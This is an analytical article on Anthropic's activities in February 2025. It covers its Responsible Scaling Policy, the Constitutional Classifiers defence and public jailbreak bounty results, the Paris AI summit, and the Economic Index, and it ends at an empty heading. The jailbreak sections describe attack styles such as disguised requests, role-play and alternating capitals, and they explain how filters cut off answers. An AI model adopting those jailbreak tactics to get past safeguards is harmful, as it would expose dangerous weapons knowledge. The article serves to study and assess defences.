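# Anthropic in February 2025: Constitutional Classifiers, the Paris summit and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

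## Background: Anthropic and its safety rules in early 2025

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops the Claude family of large language models. In February 2025 it published a defence against attempts to trick its models into giving dangerous answers, and paid members of the public who broke it. It also released its first data on how people use AI at work, criticised an international AI summit in Paris, signed a memorandum with the UK government, and launched a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a programming tool, Claude Code. The company, then four years old, was selling some of the most capable AI systems in the world while warning that such systems could become catastrophically dangerous. Most of the arguments about that month arose because it was doing both.

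### The company and its rivals

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2023). They became Anthropic's chief executive and president, respectively. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Dario left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

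Anthropic released the first Claude in March 2023. A year later it released Claude 3 in three sizes, the small Haiku, the mid-sized Sonnet and the large Opus. In June 2024 it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus. On 22 October 2024 it released an upgraded version under the same name, along with a test version of "computer use", which lets the model look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type (Anthropic, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still Anthropic's leading model at the start of February 2025.

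Much of Anthropic's money came from two companies that also build their own AI. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a further $4 billion from Amazon, which brought Amazon's total to $8 billion and left it a minority investor. Google agreed in January 2025 to add more than $1 billion to an earlier $2 billion, according to a CNBC report republished by NBC Miami (2025). According to the same report, Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in December 2024, roughly ten times the level of a year before, and most of it came from business customers. A week after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic (2025) told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025. A company growing that fast gives up a lot of revenue when it holds back a release, which is relevant to the question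 of who decides on releases.

Anthropic's competitors included Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the pressure that winter came mainly from reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This helps most with mathematics and programming. OpenAI started the trend with o1 in September 2024 and announced the stronger o3 on 20 December. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on many tests and whose weights anyone could download. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run and retrain it without the developer's filters. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, on 31 January. Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale until Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons this way when the user switches on its "extended thinking" mode.

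### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, following a framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policy's central promise is that Anthropic will not train or release a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company hoped that other developers would copy the policy and that regulators might learn from it.

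The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and was still in force in February 2025. Anthropic replaced it with a complete rewrite in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July of that year.

Anthropic's 2024 policy relies on two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the current safeguards are no longer enough.

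One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with working without it, is called uplift. If one group of science graduates planned a laboratory procedure with the model and another planned the same procedure with only a search engine, the gap between their results would be an estimate of the uplift. Anthropic chose the online resources of 2023 as its baseline and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist knowledge at the outset. It admitted in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also kept its detailed list of worrying CBRN capabilities confidential, sharing it only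 with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but it prevents outside readers from knowing exactly where the threshold lies.

The other threshold concerns AI research itself. A model crosses it if it could fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it caused AI progress to speed up dramatically. Anthropic defined a dramatic speedup as two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate occurring in one year. It measured progress in what it calls effective compute, which combines the raw computation behind a model with improvements in method. By its rough estimate, the computation that went into leading models grew 4.2 times a year over that period, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and refinements after the main training run contributed another factor of 3, for a total of about 35 times a year. The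 threshold is therefore 35 squared, or roughly 1,000 times, in one year. As an earlier warning sign, the company used a checkpoint that a model reached if it could do, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

Cyberattacks had no threshold in this version. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing them.

The safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2, the baseline, applied to every Anthropic model when the policy came out. It includes training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic detection of misuse, published safety documentation, and security that can stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds stricter standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard requires protection that withstands persistent attempts at misuse. The security standard requires Anthropic to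 protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from a state that specifically targets the company. A model past the CBRN threshold must meet both standards, while one past the AI research threshold must meet at least the security standard, though Anthropic expected to require more.

### Who decides a model's level

Anthropic must do a full assessment when a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed. In practice this means four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Testers must use versions without safety training, because refusals could mask a model's capabilities. They must also allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

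Unless Anthropic can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, the policy requires it to treat the model as having crossed it. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet put in place, the policy provides for temporary measures of equal strength and, if those fail, for withdrawing the model. Anthropic would also have to pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that requires ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

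Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, its report on the model's safety tests, describes how the company decides on a release. An internal group, the Frontier Red Team, tests the model and writes a capability report, which a separate internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both documents and make the decision. Before the release, they share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. The 2024 policy does not make the release depend on a vote by either body. Jared Kaplan was the Responsible Scaling Officer in February 2025, and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) records his appointment. Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer, and both he and the chief executive had co-founded the company whose model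 they were judging.

Outsiders carried out some checks on Anthropic, but its policy gave none of them the power to stop a release. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, to seek comments from external experts, and to commission a review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures, though not of whether its conclusions were right. Governments had also begun testing its models before release. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute had examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the American and British institutes' joint test of the October upgrade.

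The record of the first year was fairly reassuring, though it relied on Anthropic's review of its own compliance. The review found small lapses: one set of tests had finished three days late, and some had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. I think the second lapse matters more, because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case. The 2024 policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

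### Why jailbreaks matter to the policy

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give harmful answers that it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes some crude ones, such as overwhelming the model with a very long prompt or writing the request in alternating capital and lowercase letters. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because someone trying to make a weapon would have many questions, and a jailbreak that worked on only one would help them little.

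The RSP allows Anthropic to release a model that is well below the CBRN threshold, or one that is above it but has safeguards to keep users from getting dangerous knowledge. Jailbreaking a model well below the threshold reveals little that a determined person could not have found elsewhere. Above the threshold, a jailbreak could expose the dangerous knowledge, so the case for release depends entirely on the safeguards holding. Anthropic knew of no deep-learning model in commercial use that was fully robust to such attacks, although researchers had described the problem more than ten years earlier.

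The ASL-3 deployment standard relies on red teaming, or attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. For example, a company might offer outside hackers a prize for getting a model to answer all ten questions on a forbidden list. To meet the standard, Anthropic must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. Anthropic did not specify how many hours of attack a system must survive or what result counts as a failure. It noted that a model with downloadable weights might never meet the standard, because retraining can easily remove the protections.

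Anthropic's plan for ASL-3, published with the October 2024 policy, had four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The work it published in February 2025 concerns the real-time filters. These are classifiers, separate models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and block whatever they score as harmful. A good classifier blocks a recipe for mustard gas but not one for mustard. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", here a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. The system card gives the example of a Minecraft player who asks which buildings in the video game would cause the most casualties if destroyed, and gets a lecture about violence.

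### The events of February 2025

The Economic Index, Anthropic's research on how people use Claude at work and the second item in the month's calendar, distinguishes automation from augmentation. In automation, the AI does the task, as when a programmer hands over faulty code and gets back a repaired version. In augmentation, the AI works on the task with the person, as when the programmer discusses the fault with Claude, tries a fix and comes back with questions.

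| Date (2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 February | *Constitutional Classifiers* paper; start of the public jailbreaking challenge |
| 10 February | Anthropic Economic Index |
| 11 February | Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI Action Summit |
| 13 February | Results of the jailbreaking challenge; signing of the memorandum of understanding with the UK government (published on 14 February) |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code |

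These events raised three questions that people still dispute. Can safeguards against misuse withstand skilled, motivated attackers? What should governments do about a technology whose own developers call it dangerous? Can a company judge whether a product it wants to sell is safe to release?

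## Can jailbreaks be stopped? Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published on 3 February 2025, describes Anthropic's use of one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. An attack has to get past both classifiers and the model's own refusal training. Anthropic compared this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. It hoped the classifiers would eventually let it release models above the CBRN threshold.

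### How the classifiers work

The method starts with a constitution. The one for chemical weapons restricts conversations about acquiring, producing or dispersing the chemicals on the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A much longer list covers what the classifiers should let through, such as kitchen chemistry, cleaning products and school laboratory work. It also includes crimes such as counterfeiting money, because they are unrelated to chemical weapons.

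Anthropic's researchers use the constitution to generate training data. A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse, writes requests on every topic and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same request in many forms. The researchers also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add harmless requests from contractors. When a new kind of attack appears, they can amend the constitution and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

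The input classifier reads the whole prompt and blocks it if the score is too high. The output classifier has a harder job, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. It therefore gives a score at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. The score estimates, from the part written so far, the probability that the complete answer is harmful. Anthropic trained this classifier to minimise the following loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are:

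$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\, p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and the label $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After $T'$ tokens the classifier gives a probability $p$ that the whole answer is harmful. The sum adds the binary cross-entropy penalty at every position, which is $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. Partway through a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so detecting harm early lowers the total. A score of 0.9 on a harmless answer also adds 2.3, which discourages false alarms. The term weighted by $\lambda$ is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, and it keeps the classifier close to its original language training.

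If the threshold were 0.5 and the first seven words of an answer scored 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12, 0.21, 0.38 and 0.64, the user would see six words and the answer would stop at the seventh. The system does not resume an answer it has cut off, even if the eighth word would have brought the score back down to 0.3. To match this, Anthropic gradually switched during training from scoring each position separately to using the highest score so far. Still, in a set of 10,000 automated attacks, 117 answers already contained harmful information by the time the output classifier cut them off.

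### Three systems, three results

Anthropic tested three different systems that winter, and it is easy to credit one with another's numbers.

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with very strict settings. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten CBRN questions. Anthropic estimated that they worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on hours the attackers reported themselves, which may be too high. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of a helpful-only model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. When Anthropic required full detail, no report had more than five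 qualifying answers, and the most successful attacker got six across several reports.

One report did seem to answer everything. Anthropic discounted it because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged the answer. That is fair if only the classifier is being judged, but it is generous to the system as a whole, because an attacker would not care which part had failed. The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it ought to have been hard to beat.

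Anthropic then built an improved version, with a longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and classifiers based on a smaller, cheaper model. It tested this version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for people with chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 4.4% figure needs some caution because Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own jailbreak dataset, and because the test used prewritten prompts, whereas a human attacker can change tactics after a failure.

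From 3 to 10 February, Anthropic ran a public challenge to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The participant count apparently excludes anyone who didn't pass the first question, since exactly 339 people passed it.

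The system held for five days. In the last two days, four participants passed every level, and Anthropic found that the most successful strategies disguised requests or answers, or used role-play. The Decoder (2025) reported that Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of the paper, posted on 9 February that someone had cleared all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic announced that one participant, in fact a team of two, had found one, and that another participant's jailbreak was borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, a figure that also appears in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The prototype had withstood more hours of attack, but it refused too many requests for a commercial product.

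### Is a partial jailbreak a failure?

Anthropic argues that a practical defence does not have to be perfect, because a beginner would need nearly every answer to be detailed and correct, and could not easily tell a good answer from a bad one. It illustrated this with a simplified model of a process with many steps. Based on the results of the best attacker against the prototype, it assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

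The model also allows for partial answers, assuming that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. The chance of completing each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 for an unguarded model. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% to about 7%. For fifty steps, Anthropic reported a median reduction of 100,000-fold, but the stated probabilities give a reduction of about 36,000-fold.

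These results come from multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if success on one question has no bearing on success on the next. But a universal jailbreak by definition works on question after question. If a method that worked on one question worked on all ten, the chance of ten detailed answers would be 60%, a hundred times higher than if the questions were independent. The prototype's results suggest that the chance is somewhere in between. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than thirty answered the easiest, so the same methods did not work equally well on every question.

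Attackers can also try again. With three independent attempts at each question, their chance of getting a detailed answer to it rises from 60% to about 94%, and their chance of getting detailed answers to all ten rises to about 52%, provided they can tell which answers are good. Anthropic called its model illustrative and acknowledged that real steps depend on one another. It also thought 60% was generous to attackers, because the figure came from the best of more than a hundred people, who had received feedback on their answers.

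Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, objected on the day the paper came out that Anthropic had set the wrong target. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype had such gaps, as nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard.

The disagreement is largely about who the attacker is. A beginner who needs help with everything may fail if four answers are missing, but a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer. Anthropic's target suits the RSP's CBRN threshold, which concerns people with a basic technical background, but doesn't cover the chemist. Filters on Claude also can't stop other models from answering. When Willison put the first challenge question, about protective equipment for handling a nerve agent, to DeepSeek's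 R1, it answered.

Leike and his co-authors did not think classifiers alone would be enough either. They conclude in their paper that releasing scientifically capable models responsibly will require "complementary defenses", such as monitoring for new jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Anthropic also pointed out that participants in the challenge could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic had left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, but in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers to block whatever it found.

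The argument about the grader applies strongly to beginners but only weakly to experts, who can judge an answer for themselves. Updates help only against attacks that Anthropic notices. The challenge paid its winners to report their jailbreaks, but a real attacker would have good reason to keep one secret.

### What happened after the challenge

Anthropic next called for testers, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025 it made classifiers part of its ASL-3 protections. Its plan for these protections assumed that attackers would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, giving the slower classifiers that back up the real-time filters more chances to catch them.

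The real-time filters were less robust than the early results might have suggested. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in a previous-generation system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It defined these as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. Anthropic had moved some way towards Willison's position by counting attacks that did not get all eight answers.

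The paper describes how Anthropic replaced the older output filter, which looked only at the answer, with an "exchange classifier" that judges each answer together with the question. This took more compute, so Anthropic tried a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final production system, a linear probe does the screening, using a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with roughly equal weight.

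| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system is the best evidence that the defence is practical. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged one request in 2,000. The evidence that it is robust is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But at the rate found for the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would reveal about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak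 that produced fully detailed answers from the cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Something similar happened in June 2026 with filters against cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that hand risky requests to a weaker model, and limited Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to vetted users. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code for exploiting one.

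The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. Even so, a jailbreak the company considered limited had led to the suspension of its leading products, which is hard to reconcile with a standard that counts only universal jailbreaks.

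Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". This secondhand report would be more convincing if it included the hours of testing and the number of failures.

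Anthropic acknowledged that the field had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks when it presented its own draft. It was working on a common version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four measures: how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. Under such a scale, even a partial jailbreak could rank as serious.

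On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model mainly to work on security and alignment. Amodei still holds that good safeguards can make the risk of misuse very small. But a jailbreak can do more harm when the model is more capable, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. The pause suggests that Anthropic thinks its current filters are not good enough for its new models.

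More hours of testing without a universal jailbreak will not settle the argument, because the next expert may find one. Stronger evidence would come from outside testers who attack the system customers use, with the best automated tools, and publish how long each successful attack took. Anthropic would have a strong case if that time rose steeply from one version to the next while chemists and biologists could still get their ordinary questions answered. Low refusal rates would not be enough if attacks still took tens of hours.

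Settling the dispute over partial jailbreaks would take a different experiment. Researchers could choose a harmless laboratory process as a stand-in and give novices and trained scientists only the answers that a partial jailbreak yields. They could then compare the results with those of people who had a search engine. Anthropic could also publish which attackers answered which questions, so that others could measure how strongly success on one question correlates with success on the next. It could also report how often its slower classifiers catch jailbreaks that the real-time filters missed, which would give some idea of how well the defence works against people who are not trying to win a prize.

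## What should governments do? The Paris statement, the Economic Index and the UK memorandum

Filters on Claude do nothing about other companies' models, which is one reason Anthropic also wanted governments to act.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was limited to 100 people and focused on AI safety. The second took place in Seoul in May 2024. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The hosts shifted the main theme from safety to adoption, investment, culture and the environment. France also announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in its AI sector.

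The summit's main product was a short statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories agreed on aims such as widening access to AI, avoiding market concentration, and making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". The few concrete actions they promised were a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and more work on AI's environmental impact. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

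Sources disagree on how many signed the statement. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green counted 57 states and bodies in *The Paris AI Summit*. Business Standard (2025) reported 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, while Climate Action reported 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* put the total at 64. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency had said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so the lower counts are probably earlier. Sixty-one countries and two regional bodies seems the best figure.

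Britain and the United States had very different reasons for not signing. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Tasioulas and his co-authors, ethicists at Oxford, suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to Washington and to regulate less cautiously than the EU.

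### Amodei's complaint and the other views

In a statement that Anthropic published on 11 February, Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He forecast that AI would resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

Amodei wanted the next summit to prioritize three subjects. First, he wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI and govern the supply of chips and chip-making equipment, so that authoritarian states could not use AI to dominate militarily. Second, governments should deal with security risks, including terrorists using AI to make weapons and AI systems acting outside human control. More than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans like Anthropic's RSP, and he wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities. Third, governments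 should track AI's effects on work and eventually make sure everyone shares in the gains.

Much of this depends on how soon such systems arrive. A network of observatories was a very slow response if they were two years away, but if they were twenty years away, laws passed in 2025 could easily have targeted the wrong dangers.

There is a good argument for the French approach that does not depend on dates. The Bletchley declaration had only 29 signatories and the Seoul declaration 11, mostly from the West. A country with no AI industry may worry more about being unable to use the technology than about a laboratory in California losing control of it, so it has little reason to join a process that discusses only loss of control. But including everyone required a text vague enough for everyone to accept.

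US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He argued that European privacy law already made selling in Europe so complicated for small firms that some didn't try. He also warned that when large AI companies ask for safety rules, they may be trying to keep out competitors.

Vance's warning fits Anthropic fairly well. The company had already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would add little to its work, and tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. These interests are a reason to examine the details of its proposals closely, but they do not make the proposals wrong. Transparency rules would bind Anthropic too, and lawmakers can exempt small developers.

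The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, went further than Amodei and urged countries not to sign the declaration. It considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. Refusing makes sense if a weak text lets governments claim they have dealt with a problem, but it also means giving up any small projects that come with it.

Tasioulas and colleagues also called Paris a missed opportunity, but they welcomed the shift in focus from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They wanted democracies to agree on a shared approach to regulation. They liked Vance's promise of AI that raises wages and creates jobs, but thought it would not be credible without antitrust enforcement, incentives for technology that helps workers, and unions strong enough to influence how employers use AI.

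Their dispute with Amodei is mainly about what should come first. A government can both test models for help with weapons and enforce competition law, but a two-day summit has limited time. The two sides held similar views on work, and the job observatories partly provided what Amodei wanted. However, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) described the network as a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, which is much less than collecting new data.

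### Measuring AI at work

Anthropic released its own data, the Economic Index, on the day the summit opened. The Index started from about one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai during one week in December 2024. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) matched these conversations to O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 work tasks.

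An automated tool called Clio sorted the conversations so that staff did not have to read them. A small Claude model first discarded conversations unrelated to any occupation. Because the full task list was too long for one prompt, the researchers had arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and 19,530 individual tasks at the bottom. Claude chose the best match at each level. A conversation about a crashing web page might go first to information technology, then to website maintenance, and then to correcting errors in existing software. If several occupations shared a task, the researchers divided its conversations equally among them.

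The paper's abstract mentions "over four million" conversations, but Handa and his co-authors never explain the figure. It probably comes from adding up the samples for their five main analyses, which total 4.5 million. Three of those samples each contain a million conversations from the same week, so they may well be the same million. The main results on occupations come from one million conversations.

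Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of use, although only 3.4% of American workers have such jobs (Anthropic, 2025). About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three quarters. Anthropic classed 57% of use as augmentation, where the AI works with the person, and 43% as automation, where it does the task.

Physical therapists are right at the one-quarter mark, which would mean five tasks in the data if O*NET listed 20 for them. Handa and his co-authors found conversations that matched the job's research and patient-education tasks, but none that matched hands-on treatment or teaching patients to care for themselves at home. The figure does not show that AI did a quarter of a therapist's work, or even that a therapist was involved, since someone with a sore knee who asked Claude about exercises could have counted towards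 patient education.

The threshold for "use" was also very low. A task needed only 15 conversations from five accounts, out of a million conversations, so a larger sample would qualify more tasks. The researchers repeated the matching with a different method on 2.8 million conversations. The two sets of results had correlations of at least 0.95 for broad job categories, but as low as 0.47 for individual tasks. The 37.2% figure is therefore fairly reliable for Claude.ai, while the 36% figure is much less reliable because it depends on individual tasks.

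Augmentation leads only because Anthropic included "learning", such as asking how neural networks work, which made up 23.3% of conversations. Without it, automation would lead by 42.6% to 34.1%. But some apparent automation may be augmentation, because a user who asks for a complete memo might rewrite it afterwards, and Anthropic could not see what people did with the answers. It also left out business customers, whose use matters most for employment, and warned that Claude's reputation for coding probably inflated the share of programming.

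### What the later reports found

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added business use that September. It found automation in 77% of traffic through Anthropic's API, the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software. The first Index had missed this most automated part of Claude's use. Later reports repeated the measurements, though the figures for February 2026 are less complete.

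| Data from | Computer and mathematical work, Claude.ai | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 37% | 56% | 41% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 37% | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 35% | slightly higher | no figure | sharply lower |

The first row differs from the original 57% and 43% because Anthropic later included conversations that fitted neither label. In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation for the first time, but Anthropic had also changed the labelling model. When Appel and colleagues ran the August data through the previous model, automation was 45% instead of 49%, which would probably have left augmentation ahead.

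Anthropic (2026) changed the labelling model again for the November data, and automation fell by four points, though Anthropic still saw an underlying trend towards automation. Appel and her co-authors had found more delegation of whole tasks across many occupations with the older labelling model too, so some of the rise is probably real. But the net change from January to November 2025 was four points, as large as the difference between two labelling models' results on the same data.

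In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 36%, because it combines all the samples so far and can only go up. The same report described coding moving from Claude.ai to the API. By June, AI agents were doing long tasks so often that Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chats no longer fully showed how people used AI.

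Anthropic then surveyed about 9,700 users. Of these, 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. The respondents were all regular Claude users who had chosen to take part, and only 12% were women, so the results are weak evidence about workers in general.

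Evidence from employers is starting to suggest a similar pattern for junior staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but less hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Neither study can show how much of this AI caused, and both cover companies that are unusually keen to adopt it. Jobs that companies never advertise do not appear in Claude's logs or in layoff figures, but governments could look for this drop in hiring in payroll and vacancy records. This supports Amodei's argument that governments should do the measuring.

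### The UK memorandum

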